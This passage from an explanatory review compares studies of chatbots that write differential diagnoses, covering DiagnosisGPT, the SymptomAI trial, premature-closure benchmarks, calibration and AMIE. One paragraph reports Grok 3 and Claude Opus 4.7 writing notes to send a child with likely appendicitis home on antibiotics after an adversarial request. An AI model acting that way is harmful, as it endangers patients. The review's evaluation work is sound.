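| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.4 | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.8 | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 0.5 | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0.3 | 60.7% | 63.1% |
| DiagnosisGPT, threshold 0.5 | 1.8 | 56.9% | 62.4% |
| DiagnosisGPT, threshold 0.6 | 3.1 | 56.9% | 64.5% |

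Every model received a ready-made differential, but most still gave a diagnosis almost immediately, which looks like premature closure. Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step did not help. On the two smaller sets, it lowered the average number of questions from 0.4 to 0.2 and from 0.6 to 0.4. The two reasoning models gave a diagnosis just as quickly.

Asking more questions did not always lead to a better answer. Mixtral asked more than twice as many questions as GPT-4 on DxBench and became slightly less accurate. GPT-4 scored 1.5 points lower on Muzhi when it could ask questions. A model that asks few questions may settle on a diagnosis too early, but it may also be poor at using the answers.

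DiagnosisGPT gained more from its questions than any other model, partly because it started from a lower base on DxBench. Its final lead over GPT-4 on DxBench is two points, but repeated runs gave standard errors of about two points for each model, so the lead could be due to chance. On Dxy the lead is a convincing 10 points, but that set covers only five diseases. The general-purpose models in the comparison are also several generations old.

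The simulated patient may have made questions look more useful than they would be in real life. GPT-4 played the patient, and its instructions named the disease and had it answer from both the symptoms and the disease. If the record didn't mention a symptom, GPT-4 could still answer "yes" because the symptom is typical of the disease. A real patient doesn't know the diagnosis and so can't use it to answer questions.

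### Which part of the method helped?

Chen and colleagues also trained two reduced versions of the model. One decided when to stop without writing any confidence figures, and the other predicted a disease directly, without asking questions. The table compares both with the full model at different settings.

| Version | DxBench: questions | DxBench: accuracy | Muzhi: questions | Muzhi: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
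| Predicts directly | 0 | 55.2% | 0 | 58.4% |
| Full model, questions not allowed | 0 | 56.9% | 0 | 62.0% |
| No confidence figures | 0.8 | 59.2% | 0.6 | 59.1% |
| Full model, threshold 0.4 | 0.7 | 61.3% | 0.6 | 62.7% |
| Full model, threshold 0.5 | 1.8 | 62.4% | 1.4 | 64.1% |

Without the confidence figures, the model asked fewer than half as many questions as the full model at a threshold of 0.5, and its accuracy was three to five points lower. Some of that loss comes from asking fewer questions. At a threshold of 0.4, the full model asked about as many questions as the one without confidence figures and was still more accurate, by 2.1 points on DxBench and 3.6 on Muzhi. Those gaps are not much bigger than the variation between runs.

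The first two rows are a closer test of the list itself, because neither version asked questions. Writing out the candidates, the comparison and the confidence figures added 1.7 points on DxBench and 3.6 on Muzhi. On DxBench, asking questions then added much more.

No version removed only the list of candidates, or replaced only the entropy-based training questions with ordinary ones. The results therefore support a rule that makes the model keep asking until it is fairly confident, but they do not show that the list or the entropy calculation improved the questions.

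The threshold also lets a developer balance accuracy against the patient's time. On DxBench, raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 added about one question per case but only 0.8 points of accuracy. When the model had all of a patient's symptoms from the start, diagnoses with confidence above 0.55 were right more than 90% of the time. Overall accuracy was far lower in the interviews, probably because many of them reached the five-question limit before any candidate passed the threshold.

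A real chatbot would have to find its own candidate diagnoses instead of choosing from three that include the right one. When DiagnosisGPT did this with all 9,604 diseases, its accuracy on DxBench was 34.7% without asking questions and 44.2% after asking an average of 3.3. In a separate check on invented patients, the retrieval step put the right disease among its first three candidates 74% of the time. For the other patients, the model would begin by asking questions to distinguish between three wrong diagnoses, though it can retrieve new candidates after each answer.

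Replacing candidates partway through may also make the leading diagnosis look more likely than the evidence supports. In one published conversation, a patient reports an inflamed lump and a fever. The model lists a breast infection (0.4), inflamed lymph nodes (0.3) and a fungal infection (0.3), and asks whether the patient has a headache. When the patient reports a mild one, the model drops the breast and fungal infections, adds two scalp conditions, raises inflamed lymph nodes to 0.6 and gives that as the diagnosis. A mild headache does little to distinguish between the original three candidates. Inflamed lymph nodes seems to have passed the threshold because the new alternatives were less plausible than the ones they replaced. The model never asked where the lump was, which would have been a better question.

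### SymptomAI's trial with real patients

The SymptomAI trial is much better evidence about real conversations, because its users described their own symptoms. It ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026 and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The table lists its five randomly assigned versions.

| Version | How it asks | When it gives a differential |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Responds as it normally would to health questions | At some point before it finishes |
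| 2. Fixed standard questions | Works through a set list | At the end |
| 3. Flexible standard questions | Covers similar topics, but can skip irrelevant ones | At the end |
| 4. Own questions, running list | Chooses questions to narrow down the possibilities | At every turn |
| 5. Own questions, final list | Chooses questions to narrow down the possibilities | At the end |

The standard questions are the ones medical students learn for taking a history. They cover where the symptoms are, when they started, how severe and frequent they are, what makes them better or worse, and how they affect daily life, as well as the patient's other illnesses and risk factors.

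Participants could report a diagnosis from a health professional, either straight after the conversation or two weeks later. Of the 13,917 participants, 1,228 (about 9%) gave a usable one. Breda and colleagues had three family doctors evaluate 517 of these conversations. The main measure was top-5 accuracy against the reported diagnosis.

Two of the doctors read each conversation, with SymptomAI's candidates hidden, and each wrote their own list of five. The third ranked the three lists without knowing who had written them or what diagnosis the participant had reported. SymptomAI's list ranked first in just over half of the cases, compared with a third expected by chance. It was also more accurate than the doctors' lists. When either SymptomAI's list or a doctor's contained the reported diagnosis, but not both, it was SymptomAI's about 72% of the time.

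The doctors did as well as SymptomAI when they were confident in their own lists, and SymptomAI's advantage came from the conversations that left them unsure. Breda and colleagues suggest that the model may partly rely on how common different illnesses are. If so, its lead reflects good guessing from limited information as well as good diagnosis, much as GPT-5 succeeded when given only the opening words of a journal case.

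This comparison tested how well the doctors could interpret someone else's interview. They could not ask questions, examine anyone or look anything up, and they might have collected different information with their own questions. It is also less clear whether they were blinded when they judged accuracy than when they did the ranking. According to the main text they were, but according to the appendix they learned which list was SymptomAI's after the ranking and before they judged accuracy.

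The reported diagnoses have weaknesses too. Participants might have misremembered or misunderstood what their doctor told them, and the doctor might have been wrong. Some people already had their diagnosis when they opened the app, which could have influenced how they described their symptoms.

### Did the questions make the difference?

All four guided versions were significantly more accurate than the baseline, with p-values of 0.022 or lower. Breda and colleagues report an average improvement of 27.57% but do not specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.

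The main difference between the guided versions and the baseline was that the guided versions had to interview the patient first. Listing diagnoses does not explain this gain, because the baseline also had to list possible conditions before finishing, and every conversation the doctors scored included a differential.

List length may have contributed, though, since top-5 accuracy favors longer lists. The guided prompts specified five candidates, while the baseline's prompt gave no number. The baseline also ended some conversations without a list, contrary to its instructions. For a wider analysis of all 1,228 participants, the researchers had to generate the missing lists from the transcripts.

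Two conversations published with the study show what a good interview adds. In the one the doctors considered poor, the user's first message is "Fatigue". The chatbot asks four questions at once. The user answers "Headache", and the chatbot asks five more. When the user writes that the fatigue has lasted about a year, the chatbot stops asking questions and gives a general list of causes, including anemia, thyroid disorders, depression, poor sleep and medication, followed by advice on sleep and exercise. The reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid condition, which the list covered only as one of many common causes of fatigue.

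The better conversation begins with an urgent need to urinate, lower abdominal pain and cloudy urine. The chatbot asks only a few questions at a time and gets answers to most of them. After four rounds, it ranks a urinary tract infection first, which matches the reported diagnosis. It also lists an ovarian cyst "if you are female", because it never asked the user's sex. A chatbot that was using its differential to choose questions should have asked, since the answer could have ruled out the cyst.

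Another result suggests that the interview was the limiting factor. Breda and colleagues gave newer Gemini models the same transcripts, with the original differentials removed, and accuracy improved only slightly. A stronger model can't recover a fact that nobody asked for. It might have run a better interview itself, but this test could not show that.

An interview can't supply some facts. Across the 1,228 participants, an automated grader found the reported diagnosis among the five candidate diagnoses for 90% of mental health conditions but only 60% of hormonal, metabolic and kidney conditions, which doctors often diagnose with blood tests.

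### Standard questions or a running list?

The two versions that followed a standard history had a combined accuracy of 77.51%, and the two that chose their own questions had 72.07%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.235). If a differential is a good guide to questioning, the versions that chose their own questions should have done better.

Those figures fit 162 correct lists out of 209 and 160 out of 222. These counts give a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points in favor of self-chosen questions to about 14 points in favor of standard ones. A large advantage for self-chosen questions is therefore unlikely, at least with this model. The standard versions wrote a differential only after the interview was over.

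A separate survey of 1,509 people supports the same conclusion. They described a recent illness by filling in a fixed questionnaire, and the researchers rewrote their answers to look like a chat. The model's five candidates included the reported diagnosis for 77.7% of them, compared with 72.6% of the Fitbit users. The comparison is rough because the two groups had different illnesses and everyone in the survey already knew their diagnosis. Still, the questionnaire collected enough information for the model to do well, even though it could not adapt its questions to a differential.

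One possible explanation is that a standard history already includes many of the questions a differential would suggest. Doctors developed these questions because they are useful for so many illnesses. Following them also protects against a bad first guess, since the chatbot has to ask about risk factors even if its leading diagnosis makes them seem irrelevant. For the hip patient, a question about recent events that might have led to the symptoms would uncover the operation. But no standard question would prompt her daughter to look for spots on her chest, so the chatbot would need to have thought of fat embolism to ask about them.

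### The closest test of a running list

Comparing versions 4 and 5 comes closest to isolating the effect of a running differential. Both had instructions to think carefully about what information would best narrow the possibilities, to ask at most two questions at a time, and to rule out candidates based on symptoms the person did not have. The main difference was that version 4 also kept a running list of candidates, with a short explanation of each.

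In their text, Breda and colleagues give only the combined accuracy of versions 4 and 5, and they don't report a test comparing the two. Against the baseline, the p-value was 0.003 for version 4 and 0.022 for version 5, so if the two groups were about the same size, version 4 was a few percentage points more accurate. A difference that small could easily be chance. With about 111 conversations per version, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 17 points. Even if all 1,228 participants with a diagnosis had been split evenly between the five versions, the difference would have needed to be about 11 points.

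The two prompts differed in other ways. Version 4 had to give its final list within six turns, while version 5 had no limit. More importantly, version 4 showed its candidates to the user. Someone who sees "migraine" on the screen may start to describe their headache as a migraine, or stop answering once a suggestion sounds right. Version 5 could also have considered candidates without writing them down, since its instructions were to narrow down the possibilities.

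A cleaner experiment would hide the running list of diagnoses from users, as AMIE does, and give both versions of the chatbot the same turn limit. It would also need a third version that asks standard questions, because keeping a list is only worth the extra text if it helps the chatbot learn something that a routine history would miss.

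## Does a differential stop a chatbot from concluding too much from too little?

A differential can keep a chatbot from naming a single diagnosis too soon, but it does not make the chatbot ask for missing information or hold back advice. Models often answer too early even when researchers give them a full list of possible diagnoses.

Suppose the hip patient's daughter writes only that her mother is breathless and had an operation last week. The chatbot could diagnose a blood clot. It could list a clot, a fat embolism, pneumonia and a heart attack. Or it could say that it can't tell yet, ask whether her mother is confused or has chest pain, and tell the daughter to call an ambulance in the meantime. The list is better than the single diagnosis, but a reply that ends there gets no more information about the patient.

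In some cases, a differential would have helped. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that immediately diagnosed septic shock caused by pneumonia, without writing a differential or requesting blood tests, and missed the patient's acute leukemia. A differential that included blood cancers would have been a reason to order the tests.

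### When does a list count as holding back?

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) sets out explicit rules for coding replies in Safe-Psych, a benchmark that uses psychiatric notes. An automated grader records whether a reply commits to a diagnosis, gives a differential or names no diagnosis. It also records whether the reply asks for something specific, such as how long the symptoms have lasted, or only recommends "further evaluation". Fixed rules then turn the two codes into one action.

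| The reply | Asks for specific information | Makes a generic request or none |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to a diagnosis | Clarify | Diagnose |
| Gives a differential | Clarify | Abstain |
| Names no diagnosis | Clarify | Abstain |

A list of possible diagnoses without a question therefore counts as abstaining, just like "I can't tell." But "most likely X, but also consider Y and Z" counts as committing because it picks X, and so would many ranked differentials.

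Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) judged lists more strictly in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*. When a question lacked context but showed no sign of danger, they counted any direct answer without a request for clarification as premature closure. The same list of five causes could count as abstention in one study and premature closure in the other. Both rules are defensible, because a list can avoid choosing a diagnosis and still come with advice that the facts do not support.

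One of their cases involves a patient with recurrent hand tremors who gave little other information. With an ordinary prompt, Grok 3 wrote a detailed differential and interim advice before recommending follow-up care. This reply scored 0.08 out of 1 on criteria written by physicians. With a safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes briefly, put evaluation by a health professional first and explained when to seek emergency care. That reply scored 0.75. The advice changed too, so the differential may not be the reason the first reply scored so low, but its detail clearly added very little to the score.

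### Five models that should have held back

Handler and colleagues took 500 medical exam questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA and removed the correct option from half of them. The models could decline to answer, so choosing any option on an altered question counted as a failure. The researchers also tested the models on 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physicians' marking criteria, and on 191 adversarial queries that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers.

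Each model answered the questions with a baseline prompt and a safety prompt. For exam questions, the safety prompt told the model to abstain unless it was highly confident in an option. For the other questions, it told the model to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent, and to express uncertainty if it lacked information. Neither prompt asked for a differential. The table shows each model's failure rate with the baseline prompt, then with the safety prompt.

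| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, right option removed | 81% → 65% | 78% → 53% | 55% → 48% | 64% → 42% | 75% → 29% |
| AfriMed-QA, right option removed | 82% → 66% | 74% → 48% | 53% → 45% | 68% → 47% | 73% → 34% |
| HealthBench | 25% → 19% | 45% → 38% | 34% → 28% | 21% → 16% | 24% → 16% |
| Adversarial queries | 59% → 51% | 91% → 82% | 77% → 62% | 74% → 54% | 90% → 76% |

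The safety prompt helped every model on every test, usually with only small drawbacks. For four of the models, accuracy on the unaltered exam questions fell by an average of one percentage point. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the unaltered ones. On HealthBench questions with enough context, the models asked for clarification or escalated in about 3.5% of cases with either prompt, so the safety prompt did not make them overcautious in general.

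The failures on HealthBench were concentrated in vague questions that seemed harmless. With the baseline prompt, models failed on 73% to 96% of these, but on only 5% to 36% of vague questions that suggested an emergency. The models seem to respond much more to signs of danger than to missing information.

The prompts may have exaggerated this problem. Both the baseline and safety prompts included an instruction to give a "clear, direct" response. The safety prompt also included an instruction to express uncertainty, but none to ask a question, which is what the graders looked for in vague, low-risk cases. A prompt that required a question might do better. GPT-5.4 also graded the main results, including its own replies. Its agreement with a second grader, Claude Opus 4.7, was reasonably good (κ = 0.685), but it may have rated its own replies somewhat too highly.

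One adversarial query described a five-year-old with typical signs of appendicitis and requested notes for sending the child home on oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis, so a differential with appendicitis at the top would not have fixed the problem.

A differential could plausibly help on the altered exam questions. A model that wrote its own list before reading the options might flag that its top diagnosis was missing, or it might still rank the remaining options and choose the best one. Handler and colleagues did not test this, although the condition would be simple to add.

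### Permission to abstain

Safe-Psych contains 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, at which section there was first enough information to make one. A third settled disagreements.

In one test, models read the whole note, and the prompt told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient or fit several plausible diagnoses. To follow that instruction, a model has to recognize the alternatives, although the prompt did not ask it to write them down. The table gives averages over five runs for four of the models.

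| Model | Diagnosed when information was insufficient | Abstained when information was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Med42-8B | 92% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69% | 21% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 24% | 58% |

Mistral abstained on most of the notes that didn't support a diagnosis, but also on more than half of those that did. The models differ mainly in how often they answer, and none of the four distinguishes the two kinds of note well. The figures in the first column are less certain than those in the second because only about 9% of the notes were insufficient.

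In another test, the models received the notes one section at a time. At the first section, where the psychiatrists had usually labelled the case as needing more information, Mistral and Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more in over half of cases. GPT-5.4 did so in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Med42 in fewer than a tenth. Some of the early diagnoses came from following the prompt, which told the models to provide one. Telling them to ask when evidence was missing reduced premature diagnoses but left more cases with no diagnosis.

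Extra reasoning did not solve the problem either. When Presacan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a small reasoning allowance, its rate of unsupported diagnoses fell from 24.2% to 18.9%. With a much larger allowance, the rate rose to 23.2%, and the model still abstained on about 71% of the notes that contained enough information for a diagnosis.

### Models that already have a list

A more direct test gives the model a good differential and checks whether it waits for enough evidence to choose from it. Feng, Lu and colleagues ran this test in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), using 1,050 cases from published reports. Each case had ten candidate diagnoses, one of them correct, and an average of about 26 findings that appeared one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or give a final answer. Three other AI models had marked the point where the evidence first ruled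 out all nine alternatives, and the researchers kept only cases where they agreed.

The list did not prevent early answers. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered before that point in 99.1% of cases. Larger models were more patient, until the researchers switched on their reasoning mode:

| Model | Answered too early, reasoning off → on | Accuracy when it answered, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% → 99.6% | 59.2% → 13.9% |
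| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% → 94.1% | 72.9% → 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% → 97.3% | 70.5% → 28.5% |

This suggests that considering alternatives at length does not necessarily make a reasoning model more careful. One possible explanation is that the model, in discussing two or three findings at length, builds a case for one diagnosis and then acts on it.

Feng and colleagues also blocked every answer that came too early, which raised accuracy by 30 to 48 points among the cases a model had originally answered early. Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the right moment to answer in advance, so the researchers built a system that checks each proposed answer. In a separate call, the model must explain which findings favor the diagnosis over its competitors and whether any missing information could change the choice. A program then checks that the quoted findings appear in the patient's record.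 The system also searches a reference compiled from other case reports for findings that distinguish similar diseases.

Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points across five models. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most. It had previously left 60% of cases unanswered, so its problem was failing to commit to an answer as well as committing too early. Removing the reference lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, while removing the check lowered it by 3.5 to 9, so the reference generally mattered more.

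Waiting had no downside in this experiment because the next finding always arrived. But a chatbot has to ask for each finding, and a woman whose mother is breathless should not answer 26 questions before calling an ambulance.

In *DDX-TRACE*, models started with a short history of a patient with a neurological problem and could request scans. After every turn, they had to write their own differential of four candidate diagnoses with probabilities. In 30.9% of cases, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a sufficiently correct diagnosis after seeing every scan that physicians considered essential. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.8% of cases, and GPT-5.4 Mini, which requested an average of 1.5 scans per case, did so in 3.1%. In one case, GPT-5.4 Mini got full marks for diagnosing a rare spinal condition without seeing the relevant MRI scans.

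Early stopping only partly explains these low figures. Models also misread the images, and their average diagnosis score rose from 0.39 to 0.58 when they also received an expert's written findings. Every model used a differential, so the results can't show whether the lists helped somewhat, but they clearly did not ensure that a model gathered the evidence it needed.

### Patients who already have a diagnosis in mind

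Some patients have already reached their own conclusion when they consult a chatbot. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated this with 1,273 exam cases. GPT-4o-mini played a patient who either described the case neutrally or favored a wrong answer, stressing the details that fit that answer and playing down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose one of four answers.

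The researchers tested three prompts as remedies. They told the model to look for bias in what the patient said ("bias-aware"), to separate objective facts from opinion ("step-by-step"), or to consider all relevant medical aspects ("all-inclusive"). Only the all-inclusive prompt resembles a request for alternatives. They excluded a fourth prompt, based on worked examples, because it did not suit the final multiple-choice question. In a two-stage system, the original model held the conversation, and a reasoning model, o1-mini, read the transcript and chose the answer.

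| Model | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Biased, all-inclusive prompt | Neutral, two-stage | Biased, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 69.5% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 54.0% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 29.6% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
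| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 39.8% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

The biased patient lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 points. If the errors had been random, about a third would have matched the patient's preferred answer, but 47% to 81% did.

Only the all-inclusive prompt improved accuracy for all six models, by 2.5 to 5.5 points. The other two prompts helped some models and harmed others. The all-inclusive prompt recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the bias for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and between a tenth and just over a quarter for the other four. This is modest evidence in favor of asking for alternatives, because the prompt asked the model to think broadly, not to write a list. Zuo and colleagues also report its effect only with biased patients, so it may simply have improved accuracy in general.

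The two-stage system produced much larger gains for every model except GPT-4o, but much of this comes from letting a stronger model answer, which also raised accuracy with neutral patients. The gap in accuracy between neutral and biased patients is a fairer measure of resistance to bias. With the two-stage system, that gap fell from 39 points to 15 for GPT-3.5 Turbo but rose from 8.5 to 12 for GPT-4o. It was only about 2 points when o1-mini held the conversation itself. Bias therefore seems to enter the transcript during the interview, and a stronger model answering from that transcript can't fully remove it.

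All of these models are several generations old, and the simulated patient was unusually stubborn. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested newer models with a clinician in place of the patient. The clinician shared a differential that left out the correct diagnosis, and the model then wrote its own. Across 21 versions of eight models, the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points. It fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly at all for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 at the higher reasoning settings. Writing a differential therefore did not fully protect the models from the clinician's omission.

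### Can the probabilities on a differential be trusted?

A differential could express uncertainty more precisely if it gave each candidate diagnosis a probability. "Pulmonary embolism, 40%" is more informative than "pulmonary embolism", but only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given a 40% probability are correct about 40% of the time.

Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error. They sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

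expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 diagnoses. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 90% and 70% are right. For the other 40, its average confidence is 60% and 55% are right. Its calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the diagnoses, or 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated chatbot would score 0.

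The two common ways to get a probability from a language model are to ask for it and to use the probabilities the model calculates for its next words. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, caution that these word probabilities are not pre-test probabilities, the chances that a patient has a disease before a test. One difficulty is that a model may split its probability between two names for the same disease. Feng and colleagues used word probabilities over their ten fixed candidates. The calibration error was at least 0.31 for all seven models they tested both with and without reasoning, and it was higher with reasoning for every model.

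The probabilities a chatbot gives when asked can be too high, but they can still show which answers deserve more trust. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities exceeded its accuracy by 8.4 to 16.0 points on several medical benchmarks. On a set of difficult diagnostic cases, it gave 71% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9. Jev, a model built to attach a probability to each answer, was also overconfident. On those cases, GPT-6 Sol's probabilities were better than Jev's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

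Some models have too little confidence in their answers. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test with four possible blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude Opus 4.7 had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.08 for Gemini Pro 3. But Claude expressed high confidence less often, and it scored as well as Gemini on another measure that penalizes confident mistakes. These results suggest that Claude was too cautious. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most conditions, though its confidence was only about 75% to 85%. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, its accuracy fell to 44%, but its confidence fell only to 73%. The size of that gap is uncertain because the condition had nine trials, but readers would rely on the probabilities most in ambiguous cases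 like these.

Good calibration on one task does not guarantee it on another. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities were close to its actual accuracy on specialist exam questions but too high on 52 patient vignettes. It also points out that probabilities over a fixed set of options do not explicitly allow for the right answer being missing from the set. If a chatbot gives the hip patient a 60% chance of a clot, 25% of pneumonia and 15% of a heart attack, those add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for fat embolism. An entry for "something else" would help if the model gave it a sensible probability.

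Even a well-calibrated probability is not enough to decide what to do next. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the same probability can come from symptoms that fit several diseases, which calls for more tests, or from a case unlike any the model handles well, which calls for handing it to someone else. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that a model may report low confidence and answer anyway, because its training favors being responsive. Correcting its probabilities would not change that tendency.

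Training can help models recognize uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, the best model without special training scored 0.057 for accuracy in recognizing diagnostic uncertainty in hospital records, while models trained for the task scored 0.594 to 0.658. But outsiders often can't tell how well calibrated a commercial model is. Hu and colleagues surveyed the technical reports for major models released since GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration measurements.

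A developer can also not display the numbers. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic aid for clinicians in places with few resources. The aid's calibration error was 0.275, and calibration was worst for the most critical conditions, so it shows ranked candidates with severity labels instead of presenting probabilities as the main signal. Its first reply consists mainly of follow-up questions, alongside a differential marked as not yet ready to act on.

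## How do chatbots' differentials compare with clinicians'?

Google's AMIE wrote more accurate differentials than doctors did on difficult published cases and in typed interviews with actors. In a clinic with real patients, physicians rated its lists about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors. But AMIE wrote a list in every test, so these results don't show whether writing one improved its advice.

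Several systems share the name AMIE. The versions tested on published cases and with patient actors used PaLM 2, an older language model, which Google gave extra medical training. The version tested in the clinic used Gemini 2.5, a newer model, without extra medical training.

### Difficult published cases

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues used 302 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2013 and 2023. Each describes a real patient but is written as a puzzle, with enough clues for a specialist to solve it. For each case, two general internists from a group of 20 read everything but the ending and each listed three to ten possible diagnoses unaided. Both then revised their lists with access to search engines and reference works, and one could also use AMIE. AMIE also generated its own list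 from a simple prompt asking for the ten most likely diagnoses.

A specialist then read the full report and compared all five lists with the final diagnosis, without knowing who had written them.

| Who wrote the list | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy | Ranked first when listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% | 47% |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% | 55% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% | 49% |
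| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 49% |

The last column is top-1 accuracy divided by top-10 accuracy.

AMIE did far better than the unaided doctors, but doctors normally look things up when a case puzzles them. AMIE led the doctors who could search by only about five points in top-1 accuracy, but by about 15 points in top-10 accuracy. Its longer lists may explain part of the top-10 lead, because AMIE gave ten candidates and the doctors with search typically gave seven.

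McDuff and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of list length by counting only as many of AMIE's candidates as the doctor had written. They report 59.4% on this measure, slightly more than AMIE scored with all ten. Shortening a list can't add a correct diagnosis to it, so the two figures can't come from the same grading of the same cases, which makes the check less reassuring.

AMIE helped the doctors think of the right diagnosis more than it helped them choose it. After using AMIE, they added the right diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, compared with 37 and 12 after using search alone. But they ranked it first about as often with AMIE as with search alone. The students in Kämmer and colleagues' study got better at both thinking of the right diagnosis and choosing it when they had a complete checklist.

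Doctors using AMIE produced worse lists than AMIE did alone, so they must have passed over some of its correct suggestions. McDuff and colleagues think the doctors stuck too closely to their first lists. The experiment may have encouraged this by having them commit to a list before they saw AMIE's.

Cases like these suit a language model because each one is a finished summary of about 1,000 words, whereas a doctor seeing a new patient has to gather the facts. A model may also have learned what kinds of disease the journal tends to publish. GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis among its top ten for 42% of such cases when given only their opening words. The unaided doctors did so less often with whole cases, although the two sets of cases were different.

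Memorized text seems to be a smaller problem. On 56 cases that did not overlap with AMIE's training text, its top-10 accuracy was 55.4% and its top-1 accuracy was 35.4%, higher than for the full set. The doctors also had the advantage of seeing the images and tables in each report, which AMIE could not see.

### Interviews with actors

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, had AMIE collect the facts itself. In each of 159 scenarios, an actor playing the patient had one text chat with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each chat lasted up to 20 minutes. Afterwards, AMIE and the doctor each submitted a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses.

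Every scenario came with a correct diagnosis and a set of other acceptable ones. Three specialists, from a pool of 33, graded each pair of lists without knowing the source of either list, and the majority grade was used. They accepted exact, very close and closely related diagnoses, which is roughly equivalent to a score of 3 or more on Bond's scale.

AMIE had significantly higher top-k accuracy than the doctors for every k from 1 to 10 (p = 0.0017 for top-1 and p ≤ 0.0003 for the rest). It also did better when the specialists gave credit for any acceptable diagnosis. The doctors listed an average of 5.4 candidates and AMIE listed ten, which favors AMIE at higher values of k. But everyone listed at least three, so AMIE's longer lists can't explain its lead in top-1, top-2 or top-3 accuracy.

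To find out why AMIE did better, Tu and colleagues had it write differentials from the transcripts of the doctors' chats. An automated grader found these about as accurate as the ones from AMIE's own chats, and more accurate than the doctors'. The doctors had asked good enough questions but interpreted the answers less well than AMIE did.

AMIE's chats provided no better basis for a diagnosis than the doctors' chats did, so better questions can't explain its lead. This doesn't show that a running differential is useless for choosing questions, though, because the doctors probably had possible diagnoses in mind too.

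Specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures of the consultation. The two exceptions were recommending the right escalation of care, such as an in-person visit, and not making things up. So AMIE's better differentials did not come with measurably better advice on escalation, although AMIE and the doctors may both have done well enough to leave little room for a difference.

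The setting was unfamiliar to the doctors, who had only a few practice chats and could not hear or see the patient. The mix of patients was also unusual, because only ten scenarios were mainly about people with no new disease to worry about, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out. The test would therefore penalize a system that always suggested a disease only slightly. In a separate simulation, AMIE's differentials were less accurate when the patient had limited English.

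A later version of AMIE that can interpret images and documents also matched or surpassed primary care doctors in chats with actors, according to *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*.

### Real patients at a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025. The patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and the clinic sent the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, to the doctor who would see them. Of the 100 patients who finished a chat, 98 attended their appointment. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

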